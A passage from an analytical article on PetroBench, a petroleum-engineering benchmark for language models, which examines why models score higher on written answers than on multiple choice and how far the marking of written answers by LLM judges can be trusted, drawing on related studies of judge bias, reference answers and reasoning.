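|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.75 | 8.14 | 65.3% | 53.8% | 70.3% | 40.7% |
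| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.01 | 7.83 | 62.3% | 49.8% | 74.3% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.18 | 8.34 | 54.7% | 39.6% | 70.3% | 40.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 7.10 | 6.75 | 48.0% | 30.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.33 | 8.13 | 44.7% | 26.2% | 64.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.76 | 7.84 | 43.3% | 24.4% | 65.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.74 | 6.74 | 41.7% | 22.2% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Grok 4.2 | 8.18 | 7.30 | 28.0% | 4.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
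| Reference answers | 6.47 | 6.78 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every model scored higher on both written formats, definitions and short answers, than on either multiple choice or true/false. ByteDance's Doubao came closest to an exception, with 67.5% on definitions and 66.7% on true/false. Grok 4.2 had by far the widest spread between formats. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for first on short answers but came last on multiple choice, three points above chance.

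Without Grok, the models average 67.5% on true/false and 51.4% on multiple choice, but correcting for guessing brings those averages to 35.0% and 35.2%. Models that knew about 35% of the answers in each format and guessed the rest would show almost exactly this 16-point gap. Wang and colleagues write that the gap is smaller than expected, and infer that the models aren't simply benefiting from better odds on true/false. The 35% is a rough estimate, since models rarely guess blindly.

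GPT-5.4's place is uncertain because its branch scores add up to 141, not the stated 125. If 141 is right, its multiple-choice score is 47.0% (29.3% corrected) and it moves up from seventh place to fifth. Gemini 3 Pro's branch scores add up to one more than its total, but this doesn't change the ranking.

The models' ranking also depends on the format. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.91 between multiple choice and true/false, but about −0.03 between multiple choice and short answers. Grok accounts for much of the second result, which rises to 0.36 without it. These numbers are imprecise because they come from only eight models, but a company that chose a model by its short answers could pick the one that did worst on multiple choice.

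### How the written answers got their marks

Wang and colleagues averaged the total scores from two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. For each question, each judge scored nine answers, one from each tested model plus the reference answer. Experts reviewed only the answers on which the two totals differed by more than one point, so they could miss mistakes that both judges made. For example, if both judges gave 8 to a fluent answer with a wrong figure, no expert would see it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often experts stepped in or how much they changed.

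The eight petroleum engineers set the weights using the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions anonymously over several rounds (here two) to reach a consensus.

| Criterion | Weight in short answers | Weight in definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | – | 0.20 |
| Conciseness | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Logic | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Relevance | 0.15 | – |
| Applicability to engineering practice | – | 0.10 |
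| Professional depth | – | 0.10 |
| Up-to-dateness | – | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With $A$ for accuracy, $C$ for conciseness, $L$ for logic and $R$ for relevance, the score of a short answer is

$$S = 0.40A + 0.25C + 0.15L + 0.15R$$

A written answer can be inaccurate and still score above the average for the reference answers. A short answer with 4 for accuracy, in the band for "noticeable inaccuracies", and 9 for everything else gets 1.60 + 2.25 + 1.35 + 1.35 = 6.55, slightly above the reference average of 6.47. Accuracy counts for even less in definitions. A definition with 1 for accuracy, in the band for "fundamental misunderstanding", and 9 for everything else gets 7.0, also above the reference average of 6.78.

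The scheme's only safeguard against fluent but wrong answers is a cap of 2 points on any answer that breaks a physical law or makes a critical error in dimensions, such as giving a pressure where there should be a force. Without the cap, an answer that scored 0 for accuracy and 9 for everything else would still get 4.95.

But many engineering errors break no physical law. If a model writes that crews run the low-pressure blowout preventer test at 200 to 300 psi, the range in the older US rule, its answer is outdated but physically possible. With 5 for accuracy and 9 for each of the other criteria, the answer would score 6.95. A model with the same outdated belief would get no credit on the corresponding multiple-choice question.

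A perfect short answer gets only 9.5, so the top score of 8.18 is 86% of the attainable maximum, and the reference average is 68% of it. Perhaps the paper leaves out a fifth criterion worth 0.05. Either way, the percentages Wang and colleagues report for short answers slightly understate how much higher models score on written answers than on multiple choice.

### Why the reference answers lost

All eight models scored higher than the reference answers on short-answer questions, and six did on definitions, even though the benchmark's makers had written or approved the reference answers as correct. GPT-5.4 and Doubao scored 6.74 and 6.75 on definitions, just below the reference answers' 6.78, although according to the paper's text every model beat the reference answers in both formats.

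Wang and colleagues attribute the higher written scores to extra marks that models could earn for logical structure and depth of explanation. Models could earn these marks because the judges were instructed to read each model's reasoning as well as its answer, while the reference answers contained only conclusions.

Higher marks for logic can't fully explain why Grok and Claude beat the reference answers by 1.71 points, because logic is worth at most 1.5 points in a short answer. Across all eight models the average lead was 1.29 points, and for logic to account for all of it, the reference answers would have had to score 8.6 points out of 10 lower on logic than the models did. If the models' reasoning explains the whole lead, it must also have raised their marks for accuracy, relevance or conciseness.

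Such a spillover is possible. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found that weak judges often accept wrong answers that come with fluent reasoning, and that reasoning which merely looks good can mislead even strong judges. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, describes a three-billion-parameter model whose accuracy in judging a set of maths answers fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Its errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result, because the judge followed the student's steps to the wrong verdict. PetroBench's judges are far stronger than that model, so the effect on them is probably smaller.

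It's also doubtful that the judges could read every model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 does no separate reasoning unless the developer asks for it. If the team kept that default, the judges had no separate reasoning to read, yet GPT-5.4 beat the reference answers by 1.27 points on short answers. According to xAI's *Reasoning*, developers can get Grok's reasoning only in encrypted form, apart from readable summaries for the newer Grok 4.3. On Google Cloud, Grok's replies have no reasoning field, according to *Reasoning for Grok Models*. Grok still tied for the largest lead over the reference answers on short answers.

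This isn't conclusive. Wang and colleagues accessed all the models through a single platform and don't describe its settings, and a model can also write out its steps in the answer. The definition scores also fit the team's explanation better than the short-answer scores do. On definitions, GPT-5.4 came last and Grok sixth, and the two averaged 7.02, against 7.84 for the other six models. However, the paper attributes those low marks to faults in the definitions.

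Another explanation is that the judges probably took marks off the reference short answers for accuracy, even though these answers define what counts as correct. If every reference answer had scored 10 for accuracy, that would have contributed 4.0 points. The remaining 2.47 would then have come from conciseness, logic and relevance, an average of only 4.5 out of 10. A short textbook answer should do much better than that on conciseness and relevance.

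The scores for the definitions support the same conclusion. A bare textbook definition could lose marks for practical applicability, depth and up-to-dateness, but it would still score 7.0 with zero on all three and full marks on the other four criteria. The reference definitions averaged 6.78, so the judges must also have taken marks off for accuracy, completeness, conciseness or logic.

The reference answers may have lost marks for accuracy for two reasons. Some may be poor, since they weren't checked by several models as the objective answer keys were. The judges may also have marked brief answers down as inaccurate. On the accuracy scale for short answers, an answer with "minor omissions" gets 7 to 9, so an answer that correctly gives three causes of a kick could score lower than one that gives six. Petroleum engineers could distinguish between these explanations by marking a sample of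 reference answers and model answers without knowing which was which.

### Does fluent writing hide gaps?

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models score higher on written answers than on multiple choice. One is that when a model writes an answer, it can use its skill with language to embellish what it knows and partly hide gaps in its knowledge, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right option and leaves no room for vagueness.

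This is plausible because qualities other than accuracy account for 0.55 of the 0.95 total weight in a short answer's score. The paper reports only total scores, which are consistent with quite different levels of accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy mark needed to produce the eight models' average total.

| Average mark on all other criteria | Implied accuracy, short answers | Implied accuracy, definitions |
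|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

The last entry for definitions isn't realistic, but the others are hard to rule out. A short-answer average of 7.76 could come from answers with only minor omissions or from answers with noticeable inaccuracies. Publishing the accuracy marks separately would show which, and would require no extra marking because the judges needed them to calculate the totals.

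A good average mark for accuracy is a poor guide to how many answers are right. Suppose that half of a model's short answers get 9 for accuracy, half get 5, and all of them get 9 on the other criteria. The average is 7.75, almost exactly the models' actual average. If a stricter marker accepted only the answers with 9 for accuracy, the model would score 50%, close to the 48.5% that the models averaged on multiple choice. The marking scheme could therefore explain the whole gap, though the paper doesn't show whether the marks were distributed like this.

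Models that grade written answers can overrate them even when given the correct answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the exam that qualifies people for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o graded the written tests and was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its scores were uniformly higher than the examining committee's, mostly because it gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic, and largely overlooked the many weaknesses the committee had found in both. The comparison covers only a handful of legal texts and uses an older model as the judge, but this kind of error would raise PetroBench's written scores.

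The rubric penalises padding. Conciseness has a weight of 0.25 in short answers, and "excessively detailed" answers should get only 4 to 6 for it. Wang and colleagues still acknowledge that their judges may favour longer, fluent and well-structured answers. Grok's results may be a sign of this. It came sixth on definitions, which the team attributes to its habit of expanding too much, but it tied for first on short answers, where conciseness has a larger weight. Either its short answers were tighter than its definitions, or the judges didn't mind the extra detail there.

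### Do models over-analyse the options?

The other reason Wang and colleagues give is that some strong reasoning models over-analyse multiple-choice options and end up rejecting the right one. After examining Grok's errors, they report that it analysed the wrong options in depth and moved away from answers it could have retrieved directly.

If over-analysis were the main problem, the models that spent longest on each question should have done worst, but they did best.

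| Model | Multiple-choice score | Seconds per multiple-choice question | Seconds per short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.3% | 41.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 34.8 | 24 to 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 11.3 | 22.4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 48.0% | 15.8 | 24 to 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.7% | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.3% | 7.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.7% | 3.3 | 24 to 27 |
| Grok 4.2 | 28.0% | 4.4 | 10.0 |

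The rank correlation between time and multiple-choice accuracy is about 0.95, or 0.83 if GPT-5.4's total is really 141. Kimi and Gemini, the only models that took longer to choose a letter than to write an explanation of several hundred words, came first and second in multiple-choice accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe this pattern as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but they don't explain how it fits with over-analysis.

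Grok had little time for analysis. The paper puts a typical short answer at 200 to 500 tokens (the word pieces in which models write), and Grok took about 10 seconds for each. At that pace, it could write roughly 90 to 220 tokens, or about a paragraph, in 4.4 seconds. It may have been faster if it also reasoned silently before its short answers. Still, Kimi had more than nine times as long per question.

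Response time is a crude measure of reasoning because it also depends on each company's hardware, the network and how busy the service is. The slow models may also be better models. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers have to switch it on and off in the same model. Such experiments mostly find that reasoning helps models remember facts.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Thinking let models trained to reason recall 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. It helped more with obscure facts than with popular ones, which is encouraging for petroleum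 engineering, though recall of drilling parameters may differ from recall of Wikipedia facts.

Part of the gain seems to come from extra computation alone. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler, though performance got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of it. Real reasoning helped more than the filler, mainly because the model recalled related facts while reasoning. However, made-up facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

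These findings offer a simpler explanation for the fast models' low scores. GPT-5.4 averaged 3.3 seconds per multiple-choice question, which fits OpenAI's default of no reasoning, so it may have failed to recall many facts it had learned. Rerunning the same questions with reasoning turned on would test this.

Models sometimes reach a correct answer and then reason themselves into a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer from what they had written so far. They counted a case as harmful overthinking if the model had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. This happened on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. If overthinking explained the PetroBench results, it should do more harm on multiple-choice questions, where models have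 options to consider.

Reasoning can raise a model's overall score even when it leads the model to abandon some correct answers. On VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, one of these models, VL-Rethinker, scored 77.2% without reasoning and 79.2% with it, but abandoned a correct answer on 7.8% of the questions. The main experiments used fairly small models on questions with images, so the exact rates may differ for models like Grok and Kimi.

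Some evidence supports over-analysis as an explanation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that answer options often lowered reasoning models' scores on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a character in a story knows or believes, because the models looked for a matching option and chose distractors. On formal problems such as mathematics, options often helped. It isn't clear which result applies to a question about blowout preventers, since it requires neither a character's perspective nor a proof.

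Longer reasoning can also make models more confident in wrong facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered short factual questions at higher reasoning effort, its eventual wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 46% at low effort. The model then made up details to support them. Some of the extra errors came from questions the model would otherwise have declined to answer. Giving a wrong answer instead of declining matters less in multiple choice, where declining scores nothing anyway.

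Over-analysis could therefore have caused Kimi or Gemini to get some answers wrong, since they had enough time for it. It is a much weaker explanation for Grok, the model for which the team proposes it.

### Grok's 11 out of 100

If the drilling multiple-choice questions had four options each, random guessing would score as low as Grok did only about once in 2,500 tries. With five options, it would do so about once in 80 tries. The paper doesn't give the number of options. Something other than bad luck probably pushed Grok below chance, and there are several possible explanations.

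The team doesn't say which version of Grok it tested. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* shows that Grok 4.2 is the same model as Grok 4.20, and Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists it in two versions, one that reasons and one that doesn't. If the team used the version without reasoning, long hidden reasoning can't have caused the errors. If it used the reasoning version, the reasoning was encrypted, so it's unclear how the team could read Grok's analysis of the distractors unless Grok wrote it out in its replies.

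Wrong answer keys can't explain much of the result. Nearly every model misses a question whose key is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that no model or only one had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam and none in the others. But on PetroBench's drilling questions, Kimi's answers matched the key 65 times. Grok therefore missed at least 54 questions on which Kimi chose the keyed option, and few of those keys are likely to be wrong.

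Lost or unreadable replies are a more plausible explanation. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models behave with compressed language, audited this problem. In 45 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and setting, the marking program could read fewer than 95% of the uncompressed replies. The lowest figure was 3.7%, for a Claude Sonnet model on a commonsense test. Language can add to the problem. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a marking script for a multilingual maths benchmark that looks for a fixed phrase in each language and returns nothing if the model words its answer differently. PetroBench is probably mostly in Chinese, so a script could easily miss Grok's phrasing.

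A formatting habit alone would have hurt Grok about equally in all three branches, but it got 40 questions right in production and 33 in reservoir engineering, far more than in drilling. The other seven models together got 74% as many right in drilling as in production. At that rate, Grok would have got about 29 drilling questions right. For unreadable replies to explain the gap, the program would have had to lose about six in ten of the drilling replies that it would have read in the other branches. A fault in one batch of requests, such as a connection that kept failing, could do that. But unreadable replies may not be the whole explanation. The audit in *CAVEWOMAN* found that one small Qwen model scored below chance on three tests for reasons that the share of unreadable replies didn't explain.

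A model can also score below chance, even without over-analysis, by consistently preferring a plausible wrong option. A fast model that picks whichever option sounds most familiar would do this if the examiners wrote the wrong options to catch students who half remember the material. DeepSeek got only 23 drilling questions right, which suggests that these questions are unusually likely to mislead models.

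The true/false results make the drilling questions look even stranger. On multiple choice, the eight models averaged 38% in drilling, against 55% in production and 54% in reservoir engineering. On true/false, they averaged 71% in drilling, 67% in production and 63% in reservoir engineering, and all eight did best in drilling. According to the paper's text, production led on true/false, but its table shows drilling ahead. After correction for guessing, the drilling averages are about 43% for true/false and 18% for multiple choice.

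Wang and colleagues suggest that the low drilling scores came from gaps in the training text, but such gaps should have lowered the true/false scores too. The two formats may cover different facts, or the distractors may make the multiple-choice questions harder. Four similar pressure ranges are harder to tell apart than a true and a false statement about what a valve does.

Grok got 66 drilling true/false questions right and tied for the highest drilling score on short answers, 8.17 out of 10, so its failure is specific to multiple choice. Reading its 100 replies would quickly show whether it gave wrong letters, no letters or nothing at all. If it gave wrong letters, running both versions of Grok on the same questions with the options in a different order would show whether reasoning made its choices better or worse.

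## How far can the marking of written answers be trusted?

PetroBench's written scores come from two LLM judges that also gave poor marks to the benchmark's own reference answers. How far such marks can be trusted depends mostly on how much the marker has to know. The table lists four ways to mark an answer to a question about the pressure range of the low-pressure blowout preventer test, starting with the one that requires the marker to know the least.

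| Way of marking | What the marker gets | What the marker has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The reference answer, "250 to 350 psi" | Whether the two answers mean the same |
| Checklist | A list of points that the answer must contain | Whether each point is there and correct |
| Quality scores | Descriptions of qualities such as accuracy and depth, sometimes with a reference answer | How well the answer does on each, for example from 0 to 10 |
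| No reference | Only the question | What the right answer is, and whether this answer agrees with it |

A marker that has learned the outdated range of 200 to 300 psi can still mark answers correctly, because it only has to compare them with the reference answer. Without a reference answer, it would accept the outdated range and reject the current one.

### What a reference answer is worth

Chandak and colleagues measured how much the reference helps. They collected the answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, gave to the hardest problems in MATH. A rule-based program can check these reliably, so they treated its verdicts as the true marks. They then compared the true marks with those of several language models, using a statistic called Scott's π:

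$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they pass an answer. Correcting for chance matters because a marker that passes everything agrees with the true marks 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are right. That marker's π is about zero, while perfect agreement gives a π of 1.

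DeepSeek-V3 reached a π of 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. About half of Qwen's answers were right, so these values correspond to agreement on roughly 99% and 86% of the answers. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer, so it marked better than DeepSeek-V3 did without the reference, although DeepSeek-V3 is almost 400 times larger. Results from a multiple-choice version of the same problems had a π of only 0.26, mostly because Qwen often chose the right option for problems it got wrong without options.

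For the science questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, no program can supply the true marks, so people marked 800 answers from four leading models. The markers used web search and calculators and took over a minute per answer. Recent models that compared answers with a reference answer agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Models that marked without a reference answer did worse. For the strongest of these, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, over 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as right.

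Scores come out too high when a judge passes more wrong answers than it fails correct ones. If a judge misjudges 10% of answers, and 80% of those errors are wrong answers that it passes, its errors add 8 points to the score and remove 2, leaving it 6 points too high.

The 80% figure may be somewhat too high. The human markers weren't specialists in every subject, so they also compared answers with the reference. If a reference was wrong, they would have rejected a correct answer, and a judge that passed it would have looked too lenient. The MATH result doesn't have this problem.

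Answer matching has its own limits. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, such as by listing several pressure ranges in the hope that one matches. They also argue that only recent models match reliably, so NuclearQAv2's verbal scores should be treated with caution, because its published code uses a model from 2021. And if the reference answer is wrong, the matcher's marks will be wrong too. *IndustryBench* (2026), a test of industrial purchasing knowledge by a team led by Liang Ding, shows how common such errors could be. The team had a language model write questions and answers from standards and product records, then screened them with the same model. A web search failed to confirm 70.3% of those that passed. Some of these may have been correct but missing from the web. Even so, the team was right not to rely on a model's approval alone.

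### Marking construction documents with a checklist

A long document has no single correct version to mark it against. In AECBench, models write design proposals, structural reports and tender reviews of about 2,000 words, and Liang and colleagues had experts write criteria for marking these documents. One example divides the choice of a building's earthquake design parameters into five steps and gives partial credit for each.

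Checklists like this can catch errors that a general impression misses. Liang and colleagues describe a model that gave the correct seismic grade, which sets how strictly a building must resist earthquakes, when asked directly. It consistently got the grade wrong when it wrote a full design proposal. A judge could give such a proposal a good mark for its expression and structure, but a checklist item on the seismic grade would lower its score.

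To choose a judge, Liang and colleagues had nine models and human experts score the same architectural and structural documents. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of document pairs that two markers rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. DeepSeek-R1 agreed best with the experts overall, with 0.53 on architectural documents and 0.56 on structural ones. If there were no ties, it would have put about 77% of pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 50% for random ordering. None of the nine models reached 0.7, which Liang and colleagues count as a strong correlation.

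The models also used too little of the scale. Documents that experts rated between 0 and 2 got 4.25 on average from the models, and those rated between 8 and 10 got 7.96. The gap between these groups was 3.7 points in the models' marks, compared with at least 6 in the experts'. Part of this narrowing is a statistical effect that any imperfect marker would show, because some of the experts' extreme marks are errors. But it would still mislead anyone who took a model's 4 to mean "mediocre" when experts would call the document nearly worthless.

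Liang and colleagues corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which uses documents marked by experts to fit a curve from the judge's scores to the experts'. This cut DeepSeek-V3's average error from 2.9 points to 1.9, which is still large on a ten-point scale. Because the curve never slopes downwards, the method can't reverse the order of two documents. If the judge scores the worse one higher, the correction won't put the better one ahead.

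The judge was probably more reliable on the benchmark itself than in this comparison, because the benchmark used checklists while the comparison used broad criteria such as professional expression and readability. The judging models in the comparison gave even the worst documents more than 40% of the marks, whereas GPT o3-mini's structural reports averaged 15.6 out of 100 on the benchmark, so checklists seem to make judges more likely to give low marks. No model reached 60 on any of the three writing tasks, although all nine got at least 95% on multiple-choice questions about terminology.

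DeepSeek-R1 also marked its own documents and came first in two of the three writing tasks. Liang and colleagues say they found only marginal favouritism, but don't show the analysis. DeepSeek-R1 also led on most of the tasks that a program marked, so its first places in writing aren't suspicious in themselves. More importantly, Liang and colleagues promise a figure for how well the human experts agreed with each other, but don't give one. A τ of 0.55 would be close to the best possible if two experts reached only 0.6 with each other, but poor if they reached 0.9.

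### When a safety error cancels the mark

*IndustryBench* has 2,049 questions based on Chinese national standards and product records. Most have short reference answers, such as "an anti-static hose" for a question about cleaning up dust where it could explode. Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, compares each answer with the reference and gives it 0 to 3 points. An answer gets three points if it agrees with the reference and keeps the essential conditions and units, and two if its conclusion is right but incomplete.

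Qwen3-Max then checks the answer again, using the passage from the standard or product record that the question came from. If the answer contradicts a safety-critical requirement in that passage, such as an operating limit, its score becomes 0. An answer that explained blowout preventer testing well but gave the outdated range could get 2 points in the first check and 0 after the second.

The team compared both checks with an expert's verdicts on answers from one model, GLM-5. For the 0-to-3 marks it used weighted Cohen's κ, a relative of Scott's π that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Over 198 answers, κ was 0.798, and the judge and the expert gave the same mark 84.3% of the time. They differed by two points or more on only eight answers. Many of these involved different words for the same thing, such as "fault signal contact" and "alarm switch".

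The safety check flagged 27 of 200 answers. The expert confirmed 24 of these and found no violations that the check had missed. This is a good result, but because the sample contained only 24 true violations, the check could still miss up to about 12% of violations.

Safety errors changed the ranking considerably.

| Model | Answers with a safety violation | Score before (out of 3) | Score after | Change in rank |
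|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 2.253 | 2.083 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 2.131 | 2.071 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 2.113 | 1.807 | −5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.2% | 2.174 | 1.929 | −7 |

Many of the cancelled answers had earned substantial credit. Violations in 2.8% of GPT-5.4's answers lowered its average score by 0.060 points, so those answers had averaged about 2.1 out of 3 before they were cancelled. Kimi's had averaged about 1.4. An answer can therefore earn marks for general agreement with a reference and still contain an error that would matter a lot on site.

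Longer answers seem to make this worse. When the team turned on extended reasoning, 12 of 13 models scored lower after the safety check, and the average penalty rose from 0.150 to 0.323. In the cases the team examined, the models reached a broadly correct answer and then added details that contradicted the source. The same details could have gained marks under a rubric that rewards depth.

Models did worst on standards and terminology, averaging 1.46 points, compared with 2.21 on how industrial processes work. The safety check needs a source text, so it would be hard to apply to textbook exam questions that have only a short reference answer.

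### Length, style and a model's own work

Judges can respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it contains. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. Four of the models preferred the formatted version in 73% to 97% of the pairs. GPT-4o preferred it in 53%, close to the 57% for two human annotators. The human comparison used only 30 pairs, so the difference between 57% and 73% could be chance, but the difference between 57% and 97% could not.

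The evidence is mixed on whether judges prefer longer answers. Soumik also gave the judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no link between length and verdict in 21 judges, including these three, with correlations of about 0.01 or less.

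Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a judge has better reasons than length to choose between them. Soumik's pairs differed only in length. Marking answers from strong models may be closer to Soumik's test, because many of those answers are right and differ mainly in how much extra material they include.

Studies also differ on whether models favour their own answers. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that can also handle images, models tended to give their own answers higher scores. Soumik's results vary from model to model. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found no such preference, and neither did Chandak and colleagues when models only matched answers to a reference. The reference may help because it leaves less room for subjective judgement.

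### Why a second judge doesn't remove a shared bias

Averaging the marks of several judges can remove only the errors that differ between them. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, and two judges both add 1.5 points because it is fluent. By chance, one also marks it 0.8 too high and the other 0.8 too low. Their marks are 7.3 and 5.7, which average 6.5. The chance errors cancel, but the average is still 1.5 points too high.

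If $b$ is the bias that the judges share, $\sigma$ the typical size of each judge's chance error and $k$ the number of judges, the typical error of their average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With $b = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 1.80 for one judge, 1.66 for two and never less than 1.5, however many judges are used. On PetroBench, a shared bias of 1.5 would account for about half of the 29-point gap between short answers and multiple choice. Checking whether the judges agree wouldn't detect it, because two judges with the same bias can give almost identical marks.

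Mukherjee and colleagues looked for this pattern in answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, which five models and three people had marked. Marks for how acceptable the language was had an average correlation of 0.36 between two people and also between two models, but only 0.21 between a model and a person. The models apparently agreed with each other on a different basis than people did. Marks for whether the answer did what the task asked, a criterion with checkable requirements, had a correlation of 0.42 between model and person and 0.47 between people.

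They also tested the effect of averaging by comparing the average of several judges with the average of two people, and then comparing a third person with the same two people. They report the results as angles, which are equivalent to the correlations below. The second-to-last column shows their projection for an unlimited number of similar judges.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges | A third person |
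|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did what the task asked | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Made-up content | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

On the checkable criterion, two model judges averaged together already do better than one person. On the other two criteria, no number of judges quite matches one person, but the remaining shortfall is small, so averaging helps more than the paper's emphasis on shared blind spots suggests. The average of several people would be a harder standard to match. The criteria also aren't engineering ones, but PetroBench's "professional depth" is closer to acceptable language than to a checkable requirement.

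*IndustryBench* found a smaller benefit, probably because its judges already had a reference answer. Taking the median of three judges' scores raised κ from 0.798 to 0.818 but required three times as many model calls.

### Experts disagree too

One reply to all this is that people are poor markers too, and the correlations of 0.36 to 0.47 between people support that. People also could not mark everything. IndustryBench's 17 models gave 34,833 answers in Chinese alone, and a person spending one minute on each would need about 15 weeks of full-time work to mark them.

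Both points are right, but neither shows that a judge's marks are accurate. If experts differ at random, their errors shrink as more experts mark the same answer, but a bias that judges share doesn't shrink as more judges are added. Experts can measure that bias by marking only a sample of the answers. If the answers were short, two experts could each mark the same 200 in an afternoon, and their agreement with each other would show how much agreement to expect from a judge. AECBench doesn't report the agreement between experts, and IndustryBench used a single expert for its marks.

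The sample should also include answers from several models. IndustryBench's judge gave GLM-5's answers an average of 2.20 points, while the expert gave them 2.34. That 0.14-point difference is twice the gap between the first and fourth models in the final ranking. The ranking is unaffected if the judge is equally strict with every model, but the order at the top could be wrong if it is stricter with models that phrase things differently from the reference. A sample from one model can't show which is the case.

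### When a model's marking is good enough

For short answers with a single correct meaning, a recent model marking against a checked reference answer is accurate enough for most purposes. If it agrees with experts on 96% of 200 sampled answers, its true agreement rate is probably within about 3 points of that. Errors of this size could easily reverse a one-point lead between two models, but they couldn't account for a 27-point drop like EPRI's, assuming its marker was this accurate.

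Raw agreement, however, can overstate how well a judge matches people. Norman and colleagues found that judges agreeing with people on about 85% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, had a κ of only about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. Consistency is even weaker evidence that a judge marks well. Two of their judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts each time they saw the same pair, but both clearly favoured one position, whichever answer was in it.

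Checklists are a reasonable choice for long documents if each point is a fact the marker can look for, such as a seismic grade, and experts have marked a sample with the same checklist. Where a mistake could hurt someone, less error should be tolerated, and a separate check against the standard is worth the extra work.

Scores for broad qualities are good enough to compare drafts or find weak answers for a person to read, but they don't support a claim that models explain engineering better than they recognize facts unless the benchmark also reports separate accuracy scores and experts confirm them. An easy way to test the judge is to plant errors. Researchers could take 50 good answers about blowout preventer tests, change "250 to 350 psi" to "200 to 300 psi" and have the judge mark both versions. If the marks barely change, the judge is measuring something other than whether the answer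 is right.

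## Does the gap separate telling facts apart from explaining them?

Even if the marking were perfect, it would still be unclear why models score higher on PetroBench's written questions than on its multiple-choice questions. Models may be better at explaining engineering than at telling a true technical statement from a similar false one. The two sets of questions may also cover different material, in which case the gap is weak evidence about these abilities.

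### The case for two abilities

Wang and colleagues believe that telling facts apart and explaining them are different abilities. After examining a sample of wrong answers, they describe models with "sufficient conceptual-level understanding but insufficient fact-level precision". The models could explain the relevant principle but often failed when they had to distinguish between similar concepts or exact parameters.

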